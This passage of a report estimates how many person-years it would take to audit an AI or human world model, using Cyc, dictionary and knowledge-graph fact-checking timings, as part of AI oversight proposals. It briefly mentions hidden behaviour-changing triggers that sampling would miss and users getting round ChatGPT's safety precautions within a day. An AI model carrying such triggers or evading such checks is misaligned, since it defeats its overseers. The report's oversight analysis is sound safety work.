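# How much human work it would take to audit a world model as broad as a person's

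## What an audit of a world model is and how its cost is calculated

A world model is the stored body of concepts and facts that a mind or an AI system uses to predict and plan. Someone who moves a glass away from the edge of a table is using a world model that includes the concept of a glass and the facts that unsupported things fall and that glass breaks. Auditing a world model means checking its contents for a stated purpose, such as measuring its error rate or ruling out a dangerous item. Nobody has audited a world model as broad as an adult human's, so any figure for the labour is an estimate.

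An auditor mostly checks concepts and facts. A concept is one unit of meaning, such as "dog" or "debt", whether or not it has a label. A fact is one statement that links a concept to another concept or to a value. Database builders often write a fact as subject, predicate and object, such as "dog, is a kind of, mammal".

Some world models are written down as knowledge bases, which are collections of concepts and facts that people can read. A knowledge base is also called a knowledge graph when drawn as nodes and links. Cyc, created by the computer scientist Doug Lenat, is a long-running attempt to write down everyday knowledge in a knowledge base. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives examples of its contents: Isaac Newton is no longer alive, an apple falls if you let go of it, and an apple is not bigger than a person. An auditor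 can read such an entry and say whether it is true.

A learned world model is trained on data and stored as large arrays of numbers. Some pattern in those numbers may respond to dogs, but it isn't labeled "dog", and it may not be obvious where one unit ends and the next begins. So before an auditor can check whether a fact is true, somebody has to work out what the fact is about.

### Why anyone would audit one

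Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, studies "brain-like" AI, meaning a future system that learns and thinks on principles similar to the human brain's. Byrnes's series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) discusses how people might use such a system safely (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). In the January 2026 revision, Byrnes expects the system to learn a giant world model without labels, and to keep adding to it until it runs to terabytes and includes concepts that no human has ever had. Byrnes therefore proposes that people build the biggest and best human-legible world model they can, to help them read the AI's. For example, if an unlabelled unit in the AI's model has the same pattern of links as "debt" has in the legible model, a reviewer at least has a candidate label.

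The idea goes back to Byrnes's earlier post *Let's buy out Cyc for use in AGI interpretability systems*, which suggested paying Cyc's owner to release a database that had taken more than 1,000 person-years to write by hand. Byrnes is only moderately keen on the proposal, and thinks there is maybe a 50% chance that future programmers would ignore such a model or gain little from its being excellent rather than mediocre. Others have replied that language models can now generate much of the same material.

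Byrnes also doubts that reading a world model would be enough to make an AI safe. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes grants that people might understand any given entry with enough time, but lists four problems. First, some entries may be impossible to describe, like the thousands of unspoken habits of a charismatic salesperson. Second, if one entry takes careful scrutiny, it is unclear how anyone would deal with millions. Third, the system keeps learning as it runs, so the auditors would have to keep pausing it. Fourth, a firm that pauses its system may lose to a more careless firm that doesn't. Of these problems, arithmetic can address only the second.

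Other researchers want a checkable world model so they can base a proof on it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes systems with three components. The world model predicts the real-world consequences of anything the AI might output. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee therefore depends on the model's accuracy. A proof that a drug-design system never proposes a toxic molecule is worth little if the model is wrong about which molecules are toxic.

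Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At level 1, the model is a trained black box. At level 2, it is machine-learned, and people check whether it gives enough credence to human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature. Level 3 requires human domain experts to audit the model fully. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical law. Level 5 uses no world model and instead requires the specification to hold in every possible world. A full audit of a model as broad as a person's would be the most laborious kind of level 3 audit.

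The paper doesn't always require a model that broad. A world model can be incomplete, and the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the AI will work. According to the paper, a model of human behaviour probably can't be both readable and highly accurate. The paper therefore proposes a model that lists a set of things a person might do, without predicting which, and a proof that holds for all of them. This leaves less psychology for an auditor to check.

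Dalrymple pursued the same agenda through Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that has since changed course. ARIA (2025) explained in November 2025 that frontier AI had progressed faster than the programme's designers expected, and that improving the programme's tools now made more sense than building specialised AI systems to use them. Nora Ammann then took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reported in May 2026 that the programme had moved £18 million from machine learning to tooling, cancelled the old machine-learning strand and chosen cybersecurity as its initial focus. The programme ends in late 2027. Under the current plan, AI agents produce models and proofs, software checks the proofs, and humans audit the specifications and assumptions on which the proofs depend, which is a narrower auditing job than level 3.

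### Four purposes of an audit

The amount of reading depends on what the audit is for.

An audit may aim only to name the concept each unit stands for, such as dogs or debt. A learned model needs this work, whereas the people who build a knowledge base have already done it. The labour grows with the number of concepts. Naming the units doesn't establish whether the model's contents are true, since a model can have a concept of "whale" and still classify whales as fish.

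Checking each fact means reading every statement and deciding whether it is true. This is normally much more work than checking each concept, because a broad model holds far more facts than concepts. But the auditors learn which statements are wrong and can correct them one by one.

Measuring the average error rate is much cheaper, because a random sample will do. How many facts the auditors must check then depends on how precise an answer they want and hardly at all on the size of the model. An average can be good enough for some safety arguments. Dalrymple and colleagues give the case of a plan with *n* steps and a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that the plan is safe according to the model, the plan should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps and an error of one in a thousand, that comes to only 37%;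 with an error of one in ten thousand it is 90%. (This ε is the chance of a wrong prediction at a step. It can differ a lot from the share of false facts in the model, as a plan may use a few facts constantly and most of them never.)

Ruling out rare harmful items is a different problem. A model with an excellent average can still contain a working recipe for a nerve agent, or a hidden trigger that changes the system's behaviour, and a small random sample will almost certainly miss it. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about testing an AI's behaviour. Evaluators spent months on ChatGPT, yet users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its public release. Checking whether every fact is true might not help either, because the recipe may be accurate. Harm can also come from an interaction, which is a joint effect of two or more concepts or facts that checking each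 one alone does not settle. For example, two statements about chemistry can each be harmless alone but harmful together.

### The formula

The labour for any of these audits follows from one sum:

*hours = sum over item types of (number of items × review time × number of reviewers)*

The item types are the kinds of things auditors have to examine, usually concepts and facts and sometimes interactions. Each type has its own term in the calculation because the number of items and the time each one takes differ so much between types. Naming an unlabelled concept may require studying dozens of examples of what activates it, while many everyday facts can be checked at a glance.

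The number of items includes only those that somebody reads, which can be far fewer than the model contains. Sampling reduces this number. Compositional structure, in which general rules build many concepts and facts from fewer parts, may also reduce it. If a model derives "a spaniel has lungs" from "dogs have lungs", an auditor who has checked the general statement and the rule may not need to check the statement about spaniels or any other breed.

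Review time is the time one person needs to check one item. It should include reading the item, looking up evidence if necessary and recording a verdict. In automated labelling, a language model names or describes the units inside an AI system. This is meant to reduce review time for learned models, because the reviewer confirms a description instead of writing one. If people accept a label without checking it, the item adds no human review time, but any errors in the label become errors in the audit.

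The number of reviewers is how many people check each item independently. A second reviewer can catch what the first misses through tiredness or blind spots, but doubles the work. The number can be fractional. If two people read every item and a third reads only the 10% on which they disagree, it is 2.1.

A person-year is 2,000 hours of one person's work unless a source defines it otherwise, so dividing the hours by 2,000 gives person-years. A hundred people can do a hundred person-years of work in one calendar year if the work can be split cleanly between them.

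The sum leaves out recruiting and training the reviewers and building their software. It also covers only one pass over a model that doesn't change, whereas Byrnes worries about continual learning. If the model keeps changing, the auditors have to review whatever is new or altered each year. At a human-like rate of change, this would add little work, at least for concepts, since the vocabulary figures below imply that an adult's vocabulary grows by less than half a percent a year. An AI system that reads day and night could change much faster.

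### How much a person knows

No one has counted the concepts and facts in a human head. Three published estimates each measure a part.

The best count is of words. In *How Many Words Do We Know?*, Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016) report the results of an online vocabulary test taken by 221,268 people. Each session showed 67 real words and 33 invented ones and asked which the person knew. People lost points for claiming to know invented words. The real words came from a list of 61,800 lemmas, which are words without their inflections, so "display" and "displayed" count once. The median 20-year-old native speaker of American English knew 68% of the list, or about 42,000 lemmas, and the median 60-year-old knew about 48,200. The 42,000 lemmas belong to 11,100 word families, which are groups of related words such as "nomad", "nomadic" and "nomadism". Brysbaert and colleagues add some 4,200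 fixed expressions like "kick the bucket", whose meaning does not follow from their parts.

This number overcounts concepts in some ways and undercounts them in others. People may say yes to a word only because they have seen it before, and more demanding tests give lower totals. But the list excludes names of people and places, of which a person may know thousands or tens of thousands, and it counts a word with two unrelated meanings once.

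The usual estimate of how many kinds of object people recognise by sight is 30,000. *Recognition-by-Components* (Biederman, 1987) estimates that English has fewer than 1,500 common names for basic kinds of object, such as "chair" or "elephant", doubles that to be safe, and assumes ten visually distinct types of each. Biederman calls the total liberal. To reach it, a person would have to learn 4.5 new objects every day until the age of 18. Many of these objects are also in the vocabulary count of 42,000, so adding the two figures would count many concepts twice.

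In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how many bits a person's long-term memory holds. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or heard music and later took sensitive tests, often multiple choice, that could detect even vague memories. He compared their scores with those of people who had never encountered the material to estimate how much they had retained, then divided by the study time to get a rate. The rate was about two bits per second for every kind of material, which adds up to somewhat over a billion bits in a lifetime. Merkle thinks this estimate is probably right only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. Estimates based on the number of synapses reach ten trillion bits or more, but they measure the brain's hardware, much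 of which may be redundant or serve other purposes.

In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) mention a detailed critique of Landauer's figure, to which Landauer replied. They estimate that language alone takes about 12.5 million bits, of which 12 million are for the meanings of 40,000 words, at 300 bits each. If memory holds a billion bits, as Landauer estimated, word meanings would take up little more than 1% of it. The two methods are too different for that percentage to be exact, but it suggests that most of what an adult knows is facts about concepts rather than the concepts themselves.

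### The reference case

To make estimates comparable, this report uses one reference case: a world model with 50,000 concepts and 25 million facts, and reviewers who work 2,000 hours a year. All arithmetic on this case is original to this report.

The estimate of 50,000 concepts is the vocabulary figures rounded up. The estimate of 25 million facts has a weaker basis because it is borrowed from the approximate size of Cyc, which reflects how much Cyc's staff wrote, not how much a person knows. A plausible range for a person is 1 million to 100 million facts.

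Landauer's estimate of a billion bits allows a rough check on the figure of 25 million facts. Picking one concept out of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so a fact that joins two concepts by a predicate takes about 41 bits, assuming 1,000 possible predicates. A billion bits would hold about 24 million such facts. The close agreement is partly luck, because Landauer's billion includes pictures and tunes, facts that follow a pattern need fewer bits, and a tenfold error in either direction would change the answer to 2.4 million or 240 million.

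Biederman's test is to work out how fast someone would have to learn, and it counts against the top of that range. To hold 25 million facts by age 30, a person would have to learn about 2,300 a day, or one every 25 waking seconds. For 100 million, it would be one every six seconds, which is hard to believe if facts are stored one at a time. A million would take only about 90 a day. The count also depends on whether "stored" includes facts that nearly everyone would agree with but hardly anyone ever learned, such as that Isaac Newton never owned a telephone.

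The table shows how many person-years it would take one reviewer to read every fact. The review times are placeholders to show how the formula behaves.

| Facts in the model | 1 second each | 10 seconds each | 1 minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.14 | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| 25 million (reference case) | 3.5 | 35 | 208 |
| 100 million | 14 | 139 | 833 |

The largest entry in the table is 6,000 times the smallest, and more of that range comes from uncertainty about the number of facts than from the choice of review time. Concepts matter much less. Reviewing all 50,000 at ten minutes each would take one person about 8,300 hours, or just over four person-years. If the true number of concepts were twice as large, the extra work would be about the same as spending 1.2 seconds longer on each of the 25 million facts.

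## What it cost to write large knowledge bases by hand

Several projects have had people write down general knowledge item by item and have reported roughly how long it took. Dividing the hours by the items gives a time per item for writing, which is a related task to auditing. Some of the reported totals contradict each other, but they are based on millions of items and decades of work, which makes them better figures than those placeholders.

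### Cyc's forecasts and totals

Work on Cyc began in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an American research consortium. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) set out the first published plan, which was to translate a one-volume desk encyclopedia into a formal language. Such an encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them a single paragraph. The researchers would encode about 400 articles themselves, one of each kind. Then 10 to 50 "knowledge enterers" would add the rest by copying the entry for something similar and editing it. To enter Britannia metal, for instance, an enterer would copy the entry for pewter, another alloy, and change whatever differed. At one paragraph per person per day, which the paper calls a conservative rate, the enterers would need about 150 person-years.

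Encoding even a paragraph a day involved a lot of work. The first article the team tried was three sentences about coke, the fuel. To encode them, the team had to create entries for coking and smelting, and then dozens more for the terms used in those entries. They also wrote down the article's unstated assumptions, such as that half a piece of coke is still a piece of coke, and that nobody would turn coal into coke unless the coke was worth more. In another article, the team found six possible meanings for the statement that grebes have small wings, such as small compared with a metre ruler or with the rest of the grebe. The intended meaning was that a grebe's wings are small for its body by the standards of aquatic birds.

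In autumn 1985, each new article needed dozens of new common-sense entries. Lenat and colleagues guessed that this would fall to about one new entry per ten articles after the first few thousand.

In a better-known forecast from 1986, Lenat expected Cyc to need 250,000 rules. Accounts differ on how much labour he expected. One figure is 350 person-years, and another is at least 1,000 and probably twice that. In *CYC*, Lenat and Guha (1990) argued that the project might finish in about five years.

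Lenat's *CYC* (1995) reported that a "person-century" of effort had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million handwritten axioms, or basic statements. In 2002, when Cyc held about 1.5 million assertions (its usual word for statements), Stanford Magazine put the total at 600 person-years and $60 million. The figures for 2017 are about 1,000 person-years, $120 million and 21 million assertions. The latest totals, from Liu's obituary for the project, *Cyc*, are 2,000 person-years over 40 years, $200 million and 30 million rules.

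| | Person-years | Rules or assertions | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 forecast (lower version) | 350 | 250,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 1995 | 100 | 1 million | 12 minutes |
| 2002 | 600 | 1.5 million | 48 minutes |
| 2017 | 1,000 | 21 million | 5.7 minutes |
| After 40 years | 2,000 | 30 million | 8 minutes |

The 2017 count of items was about 84 times what Lenat forecast in 1986, and the labour was about three times his forecast, so each item took about a thirtieth of the time he expected. If the other version of the forecast is correct, Lenat was about right on labour, and the time per item was even further below what he expected.

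The totals in the table probably don't all count the same thing, and they don't show a smooth learning curve. Lenat's 1995 article mentions dozens of knowledge enterers, but a hundred person-years over eleven years is only nine people on average. Wood reports in *The Cost of Common Sense* that Cycorp, the company that took over Cyc, had 54 employees ten years after it was founded. Fifty people working for 40 years would make 2,000 person-years, so Liu's total seems to include the whole staff. The 2017 figure of 1,000 is easier to believe if it leaves out some of the people who managed the company or built software for clients. That makes 5.7 minutes a fairly low estimate of the time spent on each assertion.

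### Why the time per item fell

One likely reason is that the average item became simpler. One of Lenat's examples from 1995 is "You have to be awake to eat", a general rule that somebody had to notice was missing. Another of his examples, "Surgeons are doctors", takes seconds to think of. OpenCyc, a free subset of Cyc, had 2.1 million facts about 239,000 concepts in 2012, and most of them were simple classifications like this.

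The Cyc team once estimated that a rule took 80 minutes to write, including drawing the knowledge out of people, debugging and testing. At that rate, a million rules would have taken 667 person-years, nearly seven times the person-century Lenat reported in 1995. Either most of the million axioms took much less time to write, or the person-century leaves out a lot of work.

Software may also have written some of the later assertions. By the reported totals, Cyc gained 19.5 million assertions between 2002 and 2017 from 400 person-years of work, or one every two and a half minutes, which is very fast for people writing and testing statements in a formal language. In 1995 Cyc had already inferred and stored millions of extra statements, which Lenat kept separate from the million written by hand, but it is unclear whether the later totals also exclude inferred statements. Work for paying clients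 probably raised the rate too, because it is easier to formalise rules that a company has already written down than to work out what everybody knows about water.

Early on, the team also had to work out how to represent knowledge. They first stored it in frames, which are like forms with slots to fill in. Frames were poorly suited to statements such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" or to one country's beliefs about what another wanted, so the team moved to a more expressive logical language. They also had to divide the knowledge into contexts, because a statement like "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts" is false during heart surgery. This design work added a good deal to the average effort per axiom over the first million axioms, but much less over 21 million. Copying and editing presumably saved time as well, as predicted in the 1985 plan, but the totals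 don't show how much.

The labour forecast came closer than the item count because funding kept the staff to a few dozen people. The labour total therefore mostly reflects how many years the money lasted, and doesn't show that 1,000 person-years was enough to finish the job. Lenat's idea of what finishing would take also kept growing. He recalled in 1995 that the original aim was to write a million axioms by hand, after which Cyc would be able to learn more by reading. By 2001 he thought a typical person knew about 100 million things. He also called the exact number of assertions a "red herring", since one general rule can replace a million specific statements. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever reached general intelligence, so there is no proof that 21 or 30 million assertions cover what an adult knows.

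### Paulheim's cost estimates

*How much is a triple* (Paulheim, 2018) estimates the cost per triple, or three-part fact, of several knowledge graphs. Its estimate for Cyc is $5.71 per statement, which is $120 million divided by 21 million statements.

Paulheim also estimates that each Cyc assertion took 9.5 minutes. A thousand person-years for 21 million assertions works out to 9.5 minutes each only if everyone works about 3,300 hours a year, or 64 hours a week without holidays. At 2,000 hours a year, the figure is 5.7 minutes. The mistake may have come from mixing up units, because 5.7 minutes is 0.095 hours.

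Volunteers helped to build Freebase, so the cost of each statement in this knowledge base can't be calculated from a payroll. Paulheim assumed that writing one Freebase statement takes as long as writing one sentence of Wikipedia. Volunteers had put about 41 million hours into English Wikipedia by April 2011, according to an estimate based on the timing of their edits. This comes to 18.7 minutes a sentence, which implies about 130 million sentences. At the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, a sentence would cost about $2.25.

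The 18.7 minutes is probably too high as a time per fact. A sentence that gives a chemist's birthplace, year of birth and field of work contains three facts. The hours also include arguing with other editors, undoing vandalism and writing text that somebody later deleted. But the estimate can miss time that editors spent in a library before they logged on.

By these estimates, a Cyc statement cost two and a half times as much as a Wikipedia sentence but took less than a third of the time. The difference is due to pay, since Cyc's totals work out to $60 an hour, about eight times the minimum wage. Dollar costs are therefore a poor guide to how many hours an audit would take, unless the wage is known.

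Paulheim found that automatic extraction costs roughly 1 to 15 cents a statement, which is 15 to 250 times cheaper than manual work. DBpedia, for example, uses software to convert the fact boxes on Wikipedia pages into triples, and Paulheim priced such projects by the labour of writing the software. At those prices, 25 million facts would cost between $250,000 and $3.75 million. At Cyc's rate of pay, the same money would pay for about 2 to 31 person-years of work.

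But the software can only convert existing material, and volunteers had already spent millions of hours writing the pages DBpedia used. The software also saves labour only in producing facts. Once it exists, it can process twice as many pages with almost no extra labour, whereas a person who reads every resulting fact needs twice as long. Automated extraction could therefore make an audit bigger if the auditors intend to read everything it produces.

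### Dictionaries as a record of cost per concept

Cyc and Wikipedia mainly give a cost per fact. Dictionaries give something closer to a cost per concept, since each entry explains what a word means.

*Webster's Third New International Dictionary*, which Merriam published in 1961, has more than 450,000 entries and reportedly took 757 editor-years. If an editor-year is 2,000 hours, each entry took about 3.4 hours on average. The time per sense was lower, because many entries define several senses of a word. Much of the work was revising the 1934 edition, so the figure includes reviewing as well as writing, which makes it somewhat more relevant to an audit than a figure for writing alone. It excludes the work of outside consultants and the work on earlier editions.

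WordNet, a database of English that the psychologist George Miller started at Princeton in the 1980s, is organised more directly by concept. It groups words with the same meaning, such as "car" and "automobile", into about 117,000 sets and links each set to broader and narrower ones. That is more than twice the 50,000 concepts in the reference case, partly because WordNet separates the senses of a word and includes technical terms that most people don't know. There seems to be no reliable total for the hours it took, but at the dictionary's rate, 117,000 entries would take about 197 person-years.

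Cyc's 1995 totals imply a similar amount of work per concept. A hundred person-years for 100,000 concepts is two hours each, including the time to write about ten axioms per concept.

### Applying the rates to the reference case

The next table shows how long it would take to write the reference case at each of these rates.

| Record | Time per item | Labour for the reference case |
|---|---|---|
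| Cyc, 2017 totals | 5.7 minutes a fact | about 1,200 person-years |
| Cyc, totals after 40 years | 8 minutes a fact | about 1,700 person-years |
| Cyc, 1995 totals | 12 minutes a fact | 2,500 person-years |
| English Wikipedia | 18.7 minutes a sentence | about 3,900 person-years |
| Cyc, estimate for a full rule | 80 minutes a rule | about 16,700 person-years |
| *Webster's Third* | 3.4 hours a concept | about 84 person-years |

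The first five rows are for 25 million facts, counting each sentence or rule as one fact, and the last is for 50,000 concepts. Combining Paulheim's 9.5 minutes per fact with a 2,000-hour year would put the first row at almost 2,000 person-years, twice what Cyc's 21 million assertions are said to have taken, for only a fifth more facts.

The row for full rules is the least realistic, because hardly anyone thinks a person knows 25 million separate general rules. But it does show how much the total work depends on the kind of fact. If just 5% of the 25 million were rules that took 80 minutes each, they alone would take about 830 person-years.

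The reference case is also much denser than Cyc, with 500 facts per concept. Cyc in 2017 had about 1.5 million terms, and so only about 14 assertions per term. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because Cyc's terms include many named people, places and organisations, which the vocabulary count behind the 50,000 leaves out. Still, at 14 facts per concept, a model with 50,000 concepts would have only 700,000 facts, which is below the plausible range for a person. Writing them at 5.7 minutes each would take about 33 person-years. The low count may reflect how much was left out of Cyc more than how little people know.

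### How far writing time is a guide to checking time

Checking facts that people can read would probably take less than 1,200 person-years. Someone who writes a fact for Cyc has to notice that it is missing, decide exactly what it means, find the right terms and context, enter it, and test whether the system draws sensible conclusions from it. A checker starts with the finished statement. Once somebody has settled which of the six meanings of "small wings" applies, a reviewer who knows birds can judge the result quickly.

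A good knowledge base can also show reviewers the source of a claim, so they don't have to search for one. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) point out that people using a system like Cyc can trace an answer back through each step of reasoning and audit where each piece of knowledge came from. Experiments would have to time reviewers at work to measure how much time this saves.

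Checking a fact can take longer than writing it, though. Writers can stick to what they know. A Wikipedia editor who isn't sure when a bridge opened can leave the date out, but an auditor checking every fact has to look up each date that was included. A false statement can also take seconds to write and an afternoon to refute, especially if it concerns something obscure. And because most of Cyc's assertions are true only by default and in certain contexts, a reviewer has to consider when a statement is supposed to hold as well as whether it is true. These problems should be small for everyday facts, but 5.7 minutes could easily be too short for checking a specialist one.

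These records give little indication of how much work it would take to interpret an unlabelled unit in a learned model. Cyc's staff knew what they wanted to say about a grebe and had to work out how to write it down, whereas an auditor starts with a pattern of numbers and has to work out what it stands for, which might be small wings, waterbirds in general or something with no English name. Interpreting a unit could also take longer than the 3.4 hours spent on each dictionary entry, because the editors of *Webster's Third* could look up how other people had used a word, but nobody else has ever used the units inside a newly trained model.

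## How long people take to check a concept or a fact

The Cyc figures come from dividing decades of work by millions of statements. The evidence on checking is narrower but more direct. In a few experiments, researchers timed people as they judged between fifty and a few thousand items. Each item took about ten seconds to three minutes.

### Identifying the entity and validating the fact

*Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2019) divides the job into two steps. The reviewer first identifies the entity, the person, film or other thing the fact is about. "Michael Jordan" could be the basketball player or the computer scientist, so the reviewer has to know which one is meant before checking a birth date. The reviewer then validates the fact by looking for evidence, in more than one source if possible, and answers yes or no. Someone who has just identified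 the basketball player can check his university, children and film roles without identifying him again, often on a single web page.

This gives a simple cost function:

*time = (number of different entities × c₁) + (number of facts × c₂)*

Here c₁ is the average time to identify an entity and c₂ is the average time to validate a fact.

To measure the two times, Gao and colleagues had people check facts from a film and television knowledge graph that held about 2.65 million. Checking 174 facts about 174 different entities took 3.53 hours. Checking 178 facts about only 24 entities took 1.4 hours, or 60% less. In a smaller trial, one person checked two sets of 50 facts. The times that best fit all these results were 45 seconds per entity and 25 seconds per fact.

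With those values, the formula predicts 3.4 hours for the first task and 1.5 hours for the second, close to the actual times. (The paper gives 3.86 hours for the first, apparently an arithmetic error, since 174 × 70 seconds is 3.38 hours.) Solving the equation using only the two large tasks gives about 52 seconds per entity and 21 seconds per fact, so the split between the steps is a little uncertain.

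### What these times imply for the reference case

If a concept takes as long to identify as one of these entities, the 50,000 concepts in the reference case would take 625 hours, or less than a third of a person-year. The 25 million facts would take about 174,000 hours, or 87 person-years, which is 278 times as much work as the concepts. If there were 1 million facts, they would take about 3.5 person-years, and 100 million would take about 347.

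Checking facts takes more total time than checking concepts once there are more than about two facts per concept. The break-even is 1.8 facts per concept if a concept takes 45 seconds and a fact takes 25, or 2.4 with the alternative values of 52 and 21 seconds. Large knowledge bases tend to be above this level. The film graph has 9.2 facts per entity, and Cyc had about 14 assertions per term. The National Cancer Institute's thesaurus has 138,291 concepts and 569,810 relationships between them, or about four per concept, according to *Outlier concepts auditing methodology for a large family of biomedical ontologies*.

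That paper also says that there are too few people to audit every concept in a vocabulary of this kind. But at the rates for film facts, checking the whole cancer thesaurus would take less than three person-years. Either very little labour is available for this work, or cancer concepts take much longer to check than film facts, and both explanations are plausible.

The break-even depends on the ratio of the time per concept to the time per fact, so it would change a lot if concepts were hard to identify. In the reference case, the concepts would take as much work as the facts if each concept took about 3.5 hours, which is close to the 3.4 hours per entry that the editors of *Webster's Third* spent. So the facts take far more work than the concepts in a model that people can already read, but they might not in a learned model whose units have no names.

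The figure of 87 person-years is also based on one reviewer checking all the facts about a concept together. If the facts arrived in random order, the reviewer would have to identify the concept again for nearly every fact. At 70 seconds per fact, the total would be 243 person-years. A computer can easily sort the facts by concept if somebody has already labelled them. A typical batch would be 500 facts about one concept, or about half a day's work.

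These figures warrant caution because the two main tasks took less than five hours in total, and the reference case has about 140,000 times as many facts as either task. Gao and colleagues also treat the reviewers' verdicts as correct, so the timings don't show how many mistakes people make at this speed.

Film facts are also probably easier than average to look up. IMDb lists the director and release date of most films, but there is no similar source for a statement like "people usually feel embarrassed when they forget a name." A reviewer might accept that statement in two seconds or spend ten minutes deciding what "usually" means. Every entity in the film graph also already had a name and some information attached, so the 45 seconds covers deciding which *Twilight* an entry refers to, but not working out what an unlabelled unit represents.

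### Measuring accuracy in a large or growing graph

Gao and colleagues tested how the work needed to estimate a graph's average accuracy changes with its size, using graphs of 26 million to 130 million facts. Having people check so many facts was impractical, so they had a computer mark 10% of them as wrong at random and calculated the reviewing time with a formula. The hours needed to estimate accuracy to within five percentage points stayed nearly the same as the graph grew fivefold.

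The method picks entities at random, giving those with more facts a higher chance, and then picks a few facts about each. Three to five facts per entity usually worked best. Reviewers who checked more did extra work but learned little more about the rest of the graph.

In *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, Marchesin and Silvello (2024) tested an artificial graph of more than 100 million facts and also found that size made no difference. But they found a fault in how Gao and colleagues decide when to stop. Suppose a tenth of a graph's facts are wrong, but the first 30 that a reviewer checks are all correct. The formula in Gao's method then gives an accuracy of 100% with no margin of error, and the reviewer stops. Marchesin and Silvello recommend an older formula, the Wilson interval, which would put the accuracy between about 89% and 100%, so the reviewer would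 continue. The correction adds little work in a case like this, so it doesn't change the finding about size.

Gao and colleagues also simulated a graph that keeps growing, which is relevant to Byrnes's worry about a system that learns as it runs. The method that needed the least reviewing keeps all the old verdicts and samples only the new batch. It averages the old and new accuracy estimates, weighting each by the number of facts it covers. This reduced reviewing time by up to 80% compared with starting again.

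With the fastest method, an unlucky first estimate can distort the results for a long time. In a simulated run of 30 updates, this method hardly recovered from a bad start. An alternative that gradually replaces old sample items with new ones recovered within five to ten updates, but in tests with a single update, the fastest method took 20% to 67% less reviewing time than this alternative.

The saving also depends on old facts staying unchanged, because the simulation only added facts. Training a neural network on new material can change what it stored before, so some old verdicts might no longer hold.

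### Faster and slower reviews

More recent timings differ from Gao's mainly because of how much evidence the reviewers had to find and record.

*Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) reports how long experts took to check links that software had made between phrases in medical abstracts and entries in standard medical vocabularies. The experts had to say whether each link went to the right concept. The screen showed the abstract with the phrase highlighted, next to the concept's names and definitions. The experts checked 2,749 links in 797 minutes, or about 17 seconds each.

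Grouping the work helped here as well. A link took 13 seconds if the previous one had involved the same phrase, and 24.6 seconds if the expert had to switch to a new phrase. Martinelli and colleagues estimate that grouping saved 29% of the time, though they compared it with a simulation of the same links in random order, not a second experiment. A switch adds 11.6 seconds and each item takes 13, which implies a break-even of about 0.9 items per concept. The items are links between phrases and concepts, not quite facts in the usual sense, but identifying concepts again soon becomes the smaller part of the job.

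The fastest rate comes from *MUCH* (2025), which tests whether software can detect false claims in text from language models. People checked roughly 350 claims an hour, or about ten seconds per claim. They marked each claim only as factual or not factual, and each question in the test came with a relevant Wikipedia page.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a much slower procedure. Three professional annotators each judged 1,952 claims taken from answers to questions. For every claim, they read the question and the full answer, looked through up to ten web pages, and recorded whether the claim was true, how important it was, and which passage supported their verdict. This took 294 hours, or three minutes per judgement and nine minutes per claim. Some of that time went on judging importance, which an audit might not need. A second reviewer can use the recorded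 passages to check a verdict without repeating the search.

The table applies each rate to the 25 million facts in the reference case, with one reviewer per fact.

| Study | What people judged | Time per judgement | Labour for 25 million facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MUCH* | Claims from language models | 10 seconds | 36 person-years |
| Martinelli and colleagues | Links to medical concepts, same phrase as before | 13 seconds | 45 person-years |
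| Gao and colleagues | Film facts, entity already identified | 25 seconds | 87 person-years |
| *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* | Claims checked against up to ten web pages | 3 minutes | 625 person-years |

All four totals are below the 1,200 person-years it would take to write the same number of facts at Cyc's 2017 rate. But with three annotators per fact, as in the slowest study, checking would take 1,875 person-years, which is longer than writing the facts would take.

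A real audit would include both easy and hard facts, and the hard ones would take most of the time. Suppose reviewers could check 90% of the facts in ten seconds each and needed three minutes for each of the others. The audit would take about 95 person-years, and reviewers would spend two thirds of that time on the hardest 10% of the facts.

Some facts would remain unsettled even after three minutes. The annotators in the slowest study left 20 claims, about 1%, as unclear. In the reference case, 1% is 250,000 facts. If a specialist spent an hour on each, that would add 125 person-years, more than checking the whole model would take at Gao's rate.

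Reading a scientific source takes longer still. *Crowdsourcing and curation* reports that trained curators took about 5.5 minutes per abstract to record relations between drugs and diseases, in a workflow made as efficient as possible. A more typical time was 15 to 20 minutes. Curators find and record facts as well as judge them, so checking alone would take less time, but these figures give some idea of the effort when a reviewer has to go back to the literature.

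### How many reviewers each fact needs

The totals in the table are for one opinion per item. Tests on SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary for medical records, suggest that one opinion is often not enough. In an experiment described in Mortensen's dissertation, *Crowdsourcing ontology verification*, paid members of the public checked 200 relationships that experts had already verified. Each relationship classed one medical concept as a kind of another. The crowd found 39 errors, including the classification of septic shock as a soft-tissue infection.

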